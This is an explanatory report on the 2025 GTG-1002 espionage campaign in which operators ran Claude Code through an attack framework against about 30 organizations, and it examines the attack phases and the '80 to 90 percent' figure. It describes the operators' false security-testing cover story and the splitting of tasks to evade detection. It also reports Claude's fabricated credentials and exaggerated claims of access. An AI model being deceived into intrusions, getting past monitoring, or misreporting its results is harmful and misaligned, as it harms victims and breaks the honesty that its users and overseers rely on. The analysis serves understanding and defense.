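# The September 2025 cyberattack on about 30 organizations, carried out largely by Anthropic's Claude

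## What happened, and who made it public?

The September 2025 campaign was a cyber espionage operation in which hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do most of the hands-on work of breaking into computer networks. They worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's behalf. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating it. On 13 November, the company made the campaign public in a blog post, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a 13-page report with the same title.

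According to Anthropic, the hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judges with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors it. It estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations", its term for the hands-on steps of an intrusion, as opposed to choosing targets and approving stages. It also believes this was the first documented large attack with so little human involvement. Security researchers have since argued about much of this, and they can't easily settle it because nearly all the direct evidence comes from Anthropic.

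Even the group's name comes from Anthropic. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its internal label for actors it has observed abusing AI, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The label does not link the group to any that other security companies track under different names.

### Agents, tools and intrusions

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing and taking actions with tools until it finishes a task. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves any action to a person. The agent reads the task and picks an action, such as running a program. It then receives the program's output as text and uses it to pick the next action. A person can step in at any point in the loop but doesn't have to.

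Claude Code applies this loop to programming. A user types a request, and Claude reads the relevant files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Several copies can run at once, each on its own task. The process is much the same whatever the code is for, and the skills that help a programmer find and fix a weak spot in a company's software also help an attacker break in through it.

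A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a connection to other software to scan a network or open a web page. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A small program called an MCP server gives the model a standard description of a tool, runs the tool when the model requests it, and returns the result. In the September 2025 campaign, the human operators used MCP servers to connect Claude to ordinary security utilities, most of them open source. They built what Anthropic calls an attack framework around these utilities. This software assigned tasks to Claude, tracked progress and collected the results.

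Anthropic says the attack depended on features that AI models had lacked a year earlier, or had in a much less mature form. Models had become good enough at coding and at following complicated instructions, they could act in loops with only occasional human input, and they had access to a wide range of tools. Without the tools, Claude could only have told the operators how to do something.

The intrusion followed a fairly ordinary order. Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, finding out what systems an organization runs and which ones are reachable from outside. They look for a vulnerability, a flaw that would let them do something the owner did not intend, and try to exploit it. If that works, they have a foothold on one machine. From there they collect credentials, such as usernames and passwords, and use them for lateral movement, going from one compromised system to others inside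 the same network. They may also leave a backdoor, a hidden way to return. In a spying operation the last step is usually exfiltration, copying data out of the victim's network.

Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and a "handful" of break-ins. An organization becomes a target as soon as an attacker chooses it and starts looking at its systems, and many targets suffer nothing worse. A break-in happens only when the exploitation succeeds.

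Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for this campaign. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let defenders check whether the same attackers have hit them too. Security companies often publish a list of them along with an account of an attack. A reader at a bank or a chemical company could learn from Anthropic's November 2025 report roughly how the campaign had worked, but had nothing specific to search for in the company's logs. The omission is odd because Anthropic had said it was sharing the case to help others strengthen their defenses. When Anthropic described a Russian espionage group ten months later, it did include a section of indicators.

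### Detection and the ten days after it

Anthropic could notice the campaign because the operators needed accounts on its service, and their instructions to Claude left records it could examine. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which handles real cases of misuse, investigated the campaign.

The activity was still hard to spot because the attack framework broke the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection. Nichols and Heartfield (2025) wrote in *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, a commentary on the blog of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that the individual requests were visible but the attack was "only observable in aggregate". Their account fits what Anthropic disclosed, but it is an interpretation of Anthropic's report, since they cite no data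 of their own.

Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, worked out the extent of the operation, notified affected organizations "as appropriate", and coordinated with authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the large volume of data.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 but has not published when it began. The operators had already been at work for an unknown length of time. MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attackers' methods, dates the campaign to September 2025, which is probably the best short label but is more definite than Anthropic's account.

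Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions", but it gave no number and named no victims. It also wrote that the attackers had gained access to "major technology corporations and government agencies". If both plurals are exact, there were at least four break-ins. Validation mattered because Claude's own reports of success to the operators were not proof of a break-in. Some of the credentials it listed as working did not work. Anthropic also notes that it can see only how people use Claude, so it could not see anything the operators did by hand or with another company's model. The true number of break-ins may therefore be higher.

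The bans cut the operators off from those Claude accounts but may not have ended the intrusions. Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group had given other teams lasting access to some networks, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Neither the post nor the report covers how long they stayed or whether the victims got them out.

### The disclosure and its correction

Anthropic announced the attack about two months after detecting it and gave no reason for the gap. Fortune (2025) reported on a Friday that the post had come out the day before. Although SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news article from the same Friday, cites early reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* alongside the 13-page report, Anthropic discovered the attack and was the first to disclose it.

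The post is a summary for general readers and the report is a fuller account, though neither is long. They differ in places, including on how often Claude misreported its results. According to the post, Claude "occasionally" made up credentials or presented public information as secret, while according to the report it "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally fabricated data. Where the two disagree, the report is the better guide because it is more detailed and keeps its qualifications closer to its claims.

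Anthropic corrected the post within a day. It had originally written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and listed the change at the foot of the page. The two rates differ perhaps a thousandfold. At three requests per second, five thousand requests take a little under half an hour, which is about what one would expect from several agents working in parallel. Thousands per second would be closer to the floods of traffic that knock websites offline. The full report gives the slower rate, "multiple operations per second".

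Even the corrected rate is faster than people can type commands and read the results, so Anthropic's argument that software was doing the work still holds. But the mistake was unfortunate, because speed was among the most quotable facts in the announcement and outsiders had no way to check it.

### How retellings drifted

Many readers will have learned about the campaign from news articles, security vendors' pages and summaries of other summaries. Several details changed in these retellings, nearly always in ways that made the campaign sound bigger.

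Anthropic's own post overstated Claude's share of the work, and later accounts changed the claim further. According to the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of tactical operations. The post gives the figure as 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign", which also includes work that humans did: choosing the targets, building the attack framework and deciding which data to take. SecureWorld then applied the figure to "the intrusion lifecycle". By 5 December, Nichols and Heartfield had dropped the lower end of the range. On the blog of a company that sells security products, they described an attacker who uses agents for "90% of the attack lifecycle" and urged defenders to use agents for 90 percent of their own work.

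A more serious error was to treat every target as a victim. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) opens by saying that attackers used Claude Code "to carry out intrusions against about 30 global organizations". A few lines later it quotes Anthropic's correct version, in which the attackers attempted about thirty infiltrations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The security vendor Aviatrix likewise says that Claude extracted sensitive data, among many other actions, "across 30 organizations", before conceding that only a small number of intrusions reportedly succeeded. Even MITRE ATT&CK's otherwise sober entry lists everything from reconnaissance to exfiltration as operations "at approximately 30 entities". Anyone who reads only that sentence will conclude that data was taken from all thirty networks. If about five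 break-ins succeeded, that overstates the number sixfold.

Nichols and Heartfield's commentary also changes "roughly 30" to "over 30 different enterprise targets". The difference is small and Anthropic's figure was approximate, but nothing in the November 2025 report supports "over". Some of the targets were also government agencies, not enterprises.

Anthropic said it believed this was the first *documented* case of a large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. That wording allows for earlier attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up. Fortune presented the claim as Anthropic's, but CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign* stated as fact that the operation was "the world's first largely autonomous cyber-espionage campaign". Nobody can know that, because spies do not publish their operations and the companies that find them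 don't always publish either.

Some accounts also get the dates wrong. Aviatrix writes that Anthropic revealed the campaign in September 2025, but Anthropic detected it that month and announced it two months later. A reader relying on Aviatrix's date would think that defenders everywhere knew about the campaign while Anthropic was still investigating it.

Some news coverage gave Anthropic too much credit. Fortune wrote that the company "said it thwarted" the attack, and CryptoSlate wrote in its headline that Anthropic stopped the agents. Anthropic's own word, "disrupting", is more accurate, because it shut down accounts partway through the operation, after the attackers had already broken into several networks and taken data.

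### Unit 42's citation

Unit 42, the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is sometimes mentioned alongside the campaign but did not discover it. On 22 January 2026, Unit 42 published *The Next Frontier of Runtime Assembly Attacks*, an article about malicious web pages that call on language models to generate code while a visitor has the page open. As part of its motivation, the article cites Anthropic's reports in one sentence, saying they indicated that language models had aided cybercriminals and "played a role in AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaigns". That sentence contains no figures and no new evidence about the September 2025 campaign.

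The earlier commentary by Nichols and Heartfield, on the parent company's blog, is much fuller but relies on the same source. They credit Anthropic with identifying and analyzing the activity. They also mention that the AI Incident Database is "independently" tracking the event as incident 1263. That database collects published reports of harm involving AI, so an entry in it doesn't mean that anyone verified the case.

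The confusion over credit shows up in a summary of different Unit 42 research that Tech Jacks Solutions published in April 2026. It lists GTG-1002 with "~30 organizations targeted per Unit 42 citation", without naming the Unit 42 text. The figure originally came from Anthropic. The summary also advises readers to treat details about victims and attribution (the judgment of who carried out an attack) as "indicative rather than confirmed pending primary disclosure", though Anthropic's report had already been online for five months.

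## What did the AI do at each stage, and where did it fail?

After an operator named a target, Claude did most of the hands-on work, from mapping the target's systems to sorting stolen data. It also misreported its results often enough that the operators had to keep checking them. Anthropic's November 2025 report contains no logs or transcripts, so outsiders can judge whether the account is consistent but can't confirm any single step.

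### The attack framework

A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions, so an operation lasting days against about thirty organizations needs something outside the model to keep track of it. In the September 2025 campaign, the attack framework did this.

An operator entered a target. The framework broke the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking whether a credential worked, or extracting data from a database. It gave each task to an instance of Claude, a separate running copy of the model with its own instructions. When the instance finished, the framework stored the result, updated its record of the attack's progress, and used Claude's findings to write the next request.

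Many of these exchanges ran at the same time. In testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said that the operators had created many accounts. Separate instances of Claude on those accounts handled parts of the attacks on different targets. According to Anthropic, findings about each target stayed separate, and an attack could stop and resume days later without an operator having to reconstruct what had already happened. A human team running that many operations at once would spend much of its time keeping track of this information.

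It is less clear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic calls Claude an "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks for subordinate copies of itself. One paragraph later, it calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the attack and moved it between phases. These descriptions can both be true if some instances planned and others carried out the plans, and Anthropic writes that the operators ran groups of instances as orchestrators and agents. Help Net Security's news summary, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, gives Claude the directing role, describing it in such a setup as the "brain" of a larger workflow. But Anthropic lays out one sequence of phases for the whole campaign, which suggests that the larger system set the order and Claude chose what to look at and what to try within each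 phase.

### Ordinary tools in a new arrangement

According to Anthropic, the framework gave Claude ordinary tools, including network scanners, password crackers, programs for exploiting databases and programs for analyzing compiled software. The operators relied overwhelmingly on such tools instead of writing their own malware. Professional testers, whom companies pay to look for weaknesses, routinely use the same kinds of tools.

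Each category of tool had its own MCP server. One let Claude run commands on machines dedicated to security testing, and another let it control a web browser. Others analyzed code, tested systematically for weaknesses, or confirmed that a test had worked. The operators put their engineering effort into connecting Claude to these tools. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had applied existing methods at scale and had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

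Later figures from Anthropic fit this description. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad goals, or tactics, and hundreds of more specific techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is well above the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of attackers they rated medium risk had a similar range, and several they rated low risk used more than 30. The number of techniques also varies little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter report on the same study, gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled attackers and about 20 for the most skilled.

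Guru and colleagues nevertheless gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100, which they attributed to the way the group had chained ordinary techniques into one operation that Claude largely ran by itself. The score adds up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. It is weaker evidence than the counts because Anthropic devised the scale and then scored a case it had already called a milestone. The counts do support the narrower point that none of the group's listed methods would have stood out.

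Anthropic concluded that attacks like this could spread quickly, since anyone can get the tools. According to Graham, the group had invested significant resources, but copying a working framework takes much less skill and time than designing one that keeps many agents on task. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the same structure.

### From a target to a foothold

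Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases and briefly assesses the AI's role in each, but gives no figures for individual phases.

The operators chose the targets in the first phase, and Anthropic judged Claude's direct involvement in this phase to be minimal. Claude's part began when the framework assigned it reconnaissance against several organizations at once. The operators falsely told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing.

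Claude worked mostly alone in the second phase, reconnaissance, which the full report describes as "nearly autonomous". It used a browser and other tools to list the systems each organization ran, study how users logged in to them and note possible weaknesses. It cataloged hundreds of services. According to Anthropic's post, Claude did this in a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have taken, then sent the operators a summary of its findings.

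In one of the successful break-ins, Claude also mapped the victim's entire internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Anthropic classifies this as reconnaissance, but most of it must have happened after Claude had gained access, so the numbered phases evidently overlapped.

In the third phase, Claude looked for a usable flaw by writing attack code for the weaknesses it had found, trying the code and checking the target's responses to see whether each flaw was real. When it had enough evidence, it wrote up its findings and waited for approval. After an operator approved, Claude used the code to get in, established a foothold and began exploring from there. Anthropic judged that Claude had found the flaws, written the attack code and tested it autonomously, and wrote that Claude needed human authorization only to move on to "active exploitation".

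An operator gave that approval fairly late, after Claude had already written attack code and tested it against the target. The targeted organization might not see much difference between testing such code on its systems and using it. Anthropic illustrates the phase with a sequence of five tasks but gives time ranges instead of exact times, so the sequence is probably a composite or a typical case rather than the record of one intrusion.

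### Inside the network

The fourth phase covered credentials and lateral movement. Claude searched the compromised network for credentials, found some in internal services and configuration files, and tried them on other systems. It worked out which services each credential opened and what level of access it gave, then used the ones that worked to move further into the network. It gave the operators a map of the internal network and of the access they now had.

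Anthropic judged that Claude did all of this autonomously, choosing its next targets inside the network. The operators reviewed the credentials and authorized access to particularly sensitive systems.

Lateral movement is a better test of an agent's independence than reconnaissance. Ordinary software has scanned networks automatically for decades without having to interpret the results, but an attacker moving through an unfamiliar network has to make sense of its systems and decide which to try next. Few attackers had used an AI model for this. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of their 832 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used one for lateral movement, while 560 had used one to develop malware.

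Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases and other systems, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In other break-ins, Claude took user credentials, system configurations and what Anthropic calls "sensitive operational data". Automating the sorting may have saved the operators more labor than automating the theft, because analysts usually need days or weeks to read through a large stolen database.

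Anthropic illustrates this phase with an attack on a database. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organized and took account details, including scrambled versions of users' passwords. It identified the accounts with the most access and created a backdoor account. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. An operator reviewed its findings and approved the "final exfiltration targets".

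In that order of events, Claude set up the backdoor before anyone reviewed its work. It also downloaded the data to a "local system" before an operator approved what to exfiltrate, and Anthropic does not explain whose system that was. If it belonged to the operators, the data had already left the victim's network, and the operator could only choose what to keep. If it was inside the victim's network, the operator could still decide which data to take out.

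Anthropic cites its records as evidence that Claude did the analysis itself, since far more data went into Claude than text came out. If the operators had mainly been asking for explanations, Claude would have produced more text. The ratio proves little on its own, because an honest programmer who has Claude search a large body of code would produce the same pattern. It is more convincing together with the content of the requests, which Anthropic examined and outsiders have not seen.

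The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the attack. Claude kept notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the methods it had used and how far each attack had progressed. Anthropic judged this work "fully autonomous". The notes let one operator take over from another and let an interrupted attack resume. According to Anthropic's post, they also helped the framework plan what to do next.

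According to Anthropic, the AI's autonomy increased progressively through the phases, but the assessments of individual phases show a less regular pattern. Claude needed less from the operators during reconnaissance than during the later search for credentials, when they reviewed what it had collected and controlled access to the most sensitive systems. Writing notes without supervision also involves less autonomy than choosing a route through a stranger's network. The assessments reflect how often a person stepped in, which depends as much on where the operators wanted control as on what Claude could do alone.

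### Claude's false reports

Claude listed credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities" and report getting into an internal system when it had not.

Anthropic's post and full report differ on how often Claude made things up. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in written testimony that the models did so "frequently", which matches the report. No source gives a rate, and Anthropic has not published how many claims Claude made, how many were false or how much time the operators lost to the false ones.

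Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. The operators could check a credential by trying it. Testing credentials was among Claude's own tasks, so it is a little strange that it got this wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude skipped the test, misread the result or made up the credential. To recognize that a supposedly secret document is public, someone has to know the subject or look for another copy. A false claim of access needs a check that doesn't rely on Claude, because a model that has misread a response once may well misread it again when asked. The operators do seem to have asked. Klein gave "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" as an example of how they stepped in.

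The larger problem is that a false report looks just like a true one. If Claude lists a hundred credentials and twenty don't work, someone has to test all hundred to find the twenty. Anthropic likewise writes that the operators had to validate "all claimed results" carefully.

One mistake can also lead to others. The framework used each result to shape the next request, so a false report of access could lead other instances of Claude to try to explore a system that nobody had entered. If the false report also went into Claude's notes, an operator who took over later would receive it too. Anthropic describes no specific case of this, but the design makes it possible.

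Having to check the AI's findings slows an attack down. Claude could make several requests per second at its peak, but an operator takes minutes or longer to confirm a finding. Adding more instances doesn't help, since it produces more claims for the same few people to check. Anthropic called the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which was a fair conclusion about the models of 2025. Help Net Security wrote that the checking slowed the attack down "somewhat", which seems about right.

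Despite the errors, the operators entered some organizations' networks. Spies can tolerate many false reports because one working credential may open a whole network, while trying one that fails wastes a little time and perhaps leaves a failed login for a defender to notice. False reports would be a bigger problem in an operation where one wrong action exposes the attacker, or where no person is available to check them.

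Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that most of the attempts failed, but he didn't give reasons. Claude's errors don't explain these failures. Some targets may have had good defenses or no flaw that Claude could find. Anthropic was also banning accounts while it investigated, which may have cut some attempts short. The share of successful break-ins is therefore a poor measure of Claude's skill and could overstate or understate it.

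### What the attackers got

The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had interviewed Klein, put the "handful" of successful intrusions at "as many as four". This is the most specific public figure, and it matches the minimum of four that the plurals in Anthropic's report imply, though neither was meant as an exact count. Four break-ins out of roughly thirty targets would be a success rate of about 13 percent.

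In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets across multiple countries". The November 2025 report does not use the term critical infrastructure for any of the victims. The term may refer to the same organizations, since the US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. Or Anthropic may by then have identified a break-in at, say, a chemical manufacturer or a bank, which the US government also counts as critical infrastructure. Guru and colleagues give no number and don't mention any change from the earlier account.

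The victims' locations are also mostly unknown. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had not succeeded in breaching the US government, but would not say whether they had targeted any part of it. A month later Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the targets were systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". At the same hearing Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against U.S. organizations". Some of the companies may well be American, but in its report Anthropic said only that the targets were in "multiple countries".

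The operators did get data. In the clearest case, Claude extracted proprietary information from a technology company. The Wall Street Journal reported that the successful hacks yielded sensitive information "in some cases", so the attackers may have broken into some organizations without taking anything of value. Anthropic's post mentions "a large amount of private data", but Anthropic has not published figures or described what any of the stolen information was about, so the harm could range from minor embarrassment to a serious loss of secrets.

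The group appears to have given other teams access to at least some of the victims' systems, so the damage there probably continued after the theft. According to Anthropic, this handover came once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals, which would mean the operators considered those intrusions a success despite Claude's errors. Anthropic doesn't describe its evidence for the handover. Claude's notes would have made a handover easier, since a new team could read which systems it could reach and with which credentials.

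None of the unnamed victims appears to have come forward by December 2026. Those that Anthropic notified presumably know what happened, but companies and governments often don't disclose intrusions unless the law requires it. An organization that Anthropic did not notify would have had trouble finding out without indicators of compromise. As a result, there is no public account of the break-ins from any victim. Such an account could have shown how Claude's activity appeared in the network's logs and how much of what it reported to the operators was true.

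## What did the humans do, and what does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

The operators chose the targets, built the attack framework and decided at a few points in each attack whether Claude should go on. Anthropic puts the operators' share at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort and Claude's at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The figure for Claude is believable for the hands-on steps of an intrusion, but Anthropic published no formula, and other ways of counting put Claude's share anywhere from zero to about 99 percent.

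### Work before the first scan

Jacob Klein of Anthropic gave the fullest account of the human side in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He called building the framework the "hardest part of this entire system" and said it took the most human labor. Its developers had to write scripts, set up servers and make sure every step ran correctly. They also had to connect Claude to its tools through MCP servers, which takes coding skill and planning. Once this worked, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

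Anthropic's post says the attackers chose their targets and then developed the framework, while Klein said they had created it ahead of time. Klein's order is more plausible, since the framework took a target as input and wasn't specific to any one of them. The group could therefore also reuse it, so the effort of building it shouldn't be counted entirely toward this campaign.

The humans also had to keep their access to Claude. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators ran their many accounts through a network they controlled, which hid where the traffic came from. They also had to invent the cover story about security testing that persuaded Claude to take part.

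Nobody has published how long any of this took, and Anthropic may not know, because an engineer could have debugged the framework without asking Claude for help.

### Approval points

An approval point is a moment at which Claude's work stopped until an operator reviewed it and decided whether to go on. Anthropic's post estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" without listing them. Across its report and Graham's testimony, Anthropic mentions six human decisions:

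- entering the target
- reviewing the results of reconnaissance
- approving exploitation
- authorizing the use of stolen credentials
- authorizing access to particularly sensitive systems
- deciding which data to take out and keep

Not every intrusion would have needed all six, so the list is consistent with the estimate. CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack.

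"Per hacking campaign" almost certainly means per target. Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single organization, and in its full report, operators start "campaigns" by entering a target. The double meaning misled Lee, who writes in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organization SANS Institute, that humans stepped in only four to six times "during the entire campaign". With about thirty targets, that would be one decision for every five to eight organizations, which is impossible if an operator had to approve each exploitation. At four to six per target, the operators would have made 120 to 180 critical decisions if every attack had run its full course, but they made fewer because most of the attacks failed.

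Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on how strict the checks were. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude reported its findings about a target and did not start testing for weaknesses until a human had reviewed them. Graham likewise wrote in testimony that operators reviewed the results of reconnaissance and decided on the next step. In the full report's example of an exploitation, however, the first human step is approving the exploitation itself. Either the operators sometimes skipped the earlier review, or the example leaves it out.

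The operators also probably gave general approval for using stolen credentials, rather than deciding on each one. Anthropic says humans authorized the use of these credentials for lateral movement, but Claude tried them on one system after another by itself, and trying a stolen password is already using it.

Guru and colleagues add a detail about the last step, taking the data out, that the November 2025 report lacks. Claude gathered and compressed the data, but a human directed the final download to the attackers' own machine. This makes it more likely that the earlier download to a "local system" in Anthropic's database example stayed inside the victim's network. The final transfer still ran through the tools connected to Claude, so one analyst could count it as the AI's work and another as the operator's.

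Most approvals seem to have been brief. Technology Magazine (2026) quotes Klein's examples from The Wall Street Journal, including "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue". In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, a newsletter on the legal and policy site Lawfare, Uren (2025) calls the humans' remaining work "management-level decisions", such as accepting a risk or choosing which intelligence to collect first.

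That description fits the choice of targets and data better than it fits the reviews in between. Klein said that Claude exaggerated its access, and added, in a quotation that Futurism reprints, "that's what required the human review". A manager can approve a plan without knowing how to carry it out, but an operator who doubts that Claude really got into a database needs a technician's knowledge of what a real break-in looks like.

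The estimate of four to six also covers only critical decisions, not the times an operator asked Claude to recheck something doubtful. Anthropic has not said how often that happened.

### Where the percentage comes from

Anthropic says its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirms the figure. A company can read all three from its own records. The tempo shows that people weren't typing the commands. The volume shows how much work went through Claude, and the activity patterns presumably show when an operator stepped in and how long Claude then ran alone.

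Expressing any of these as a percentage requires choosing a unit and a total. The unit could be a minute, a task, a request or a decision, and the total could cover a single intrusion or everything the group did from its first planning meeting. Anthropic specifies neither, and its wording suggests several different totals.

According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, but they are shares of different totals if tactical work leaves out choosing the targets and building the framework, because total effort should include both.

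Graham gave two more versions to the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his spoken testimony, he said Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do", so the figure measures labor saved. In his written testimony, which is clearer, he said Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and the operators reviewed its output and directed it in the remaining 10 to 20 percent. This version counts tasks within the running operation and leaves out the months or weeks of engineering beforehand.

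Later documents describe the figure differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes it as the share of the "effort involved in an intrusion". "Effort" is probably the least suitable word, because it isn't obvious what effort means for a machine.

Anthropic's records would also leave out any time an operator spent reading stolen files or testing a password by hand. If the estimate is wrong, it probably overstates Claude's share.

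### Working through the two examples

Anthropic's report gives times for both Claude and the operator in two examples. In the first, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spends 5 to 20 minutes.

In the first example, Claude's share of the time ranges from 86 percent (60 of 70 minutes), using its shortest time and the operator's longest, to 99 percent (240 of 242 minutes), using its longest and the operator's shortest. The database example gives the same range, from 120 of 140 minutes to 360 of 365.

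Both ends of that range are unlikely, because a longer job would normally leave the operator more to read. Pairing the short times together and the long times together gives 95 to 97 percent, well above Anthropic's figure. For Claude's share of a one-hour job to be as low as 80 percent, the operator would have to spend 15 minutes on it, but the longest time Anthropic gives for that job is 10 minutes. So either the 80 to 90 percent is not a share of time, or the operators spent a good deal of time on work that the examples leave out, such as setting up attacks and checking reports that turned out to be false.

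Counting steps comes closer to Anthropic's figure. The exploitation example lists 14 actions by Claude and 2 by the operator, so Claude's share is 88 percent. The database example lists 9 and 2, or 82 percent. Both results fall inside Anthropic's range, and counting steps fits Graham's description of the figure as a share of tasks. Anthropic may have counted roughly this way, or the match may be a coincidence. A count of steps depends heavily on how finely someone divides the work. "Reviews AI findings" is a single line in each example, but it could stand for twenty separate checks.

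The table sets these results beside some other ways of counting. The rows marked "invented" use made-up numbers to show how the method works.

| What to count | Claude | Humans | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, exploitation example | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Time, database example | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Listed steps, exploitation example | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Listed steps, database example | 9 | 2 | 82% |
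| Individual requests and messages (invented) | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |
| Critical decisions for one target | 0 | 4–6 | 0% |
| Hours, including building the framework (invented) | 300 | 335 | 47% |

Claude's share of critical decisions is zero by definition, since Anthropic uses the term for the points where a human decided. Claude also made many smaller decisions. Guru and colleagues write that it chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator. If every such choice counted, Claude would have made far more decisions than the humans, but picking which of forty servers to scan next matters less than deciding to break into a government agency.

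For the last row, suppose that Claude spent the longest time in both examples, ten hours in all, on each of thirty targets. The total of 300 hours is generous, because most attacks failed before any data extraction. The operators' longest times add up to half an hour per target, or 15 hours. If two engineers also spent four 40-hour weeks each building the framework, that would add 320 hours of human work and reduce Claude's share from 95 percent to 47 percent. If the group used the same framework to attack 300 targets in all, the share would rise to 86 percent, although Claude would be no better at its job. The time spent building the framework therefore lowers Claude's share much more in a first campaign than in later ones.

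Skilled labor is harder to measure. Claude works faster than people do, so counting its hours understates how much human work it replaced. But part of what it did was routine scanning that older software also does without a human. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote just after the disclosure that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reports. Without that breakdown, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much skilled work Claude took over.

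### The ten-person team

Anthropic has made one rough estimate of the labor involved. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks" and that a human operator was still necessary. A month later, Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator.

Ten people's work out of eleven is 91 percent, close to the top of Anthropic's range. But Graham introduced the 80 to 90 percent as an example of what the ten-person estimate meant, so both numbers may well come from the same reading of the same records, and the match shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation. Anthropic has not said how skilled the ten people would be or how long they would need. It is also unclear whether the ten people represent the whole campaign or each operator's output. The full report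 refers to operators in the plural and to handoffs between them, so "one operator" can hardly describe everyone involved.

The timed examples make the ratio plausible. In the matched times, Claude worked 18 to 30 minutes for every minute of the operator's attention. An operator who did nothing but review could, in theory, keep about twenty such jobs running. Results arrive at irregular intervals and false reports take longer to sort out, so a real operator would manage fewer, and ten is a reasonable guess.

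At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell described AI as having reduced "hundreds of attackers down to 2 or 3", roughly ten times the saving Anthropic had estimated. No witness corrected him.

### Steps, supervision and expertise

People often cite the 80 to 90 percent figure to support three claims: that the AI did most of the steps, that it needed little supervision, and that it replaced expertise. The evidence is good for the claim about steps, mixed for supervision and poor for expertise.

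Claude very probably did most of the steps. Once the framework was running, Claude's share was above 80 percent whether measured by time or by listed actions, and it would still be a majority even if Anthropic's estimate were off by a fairly large amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 80 to 90 percent figure and says in the same paragraph that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. These statements could both be true in February 2026 because humans had still made the critical decisions in this campaign.

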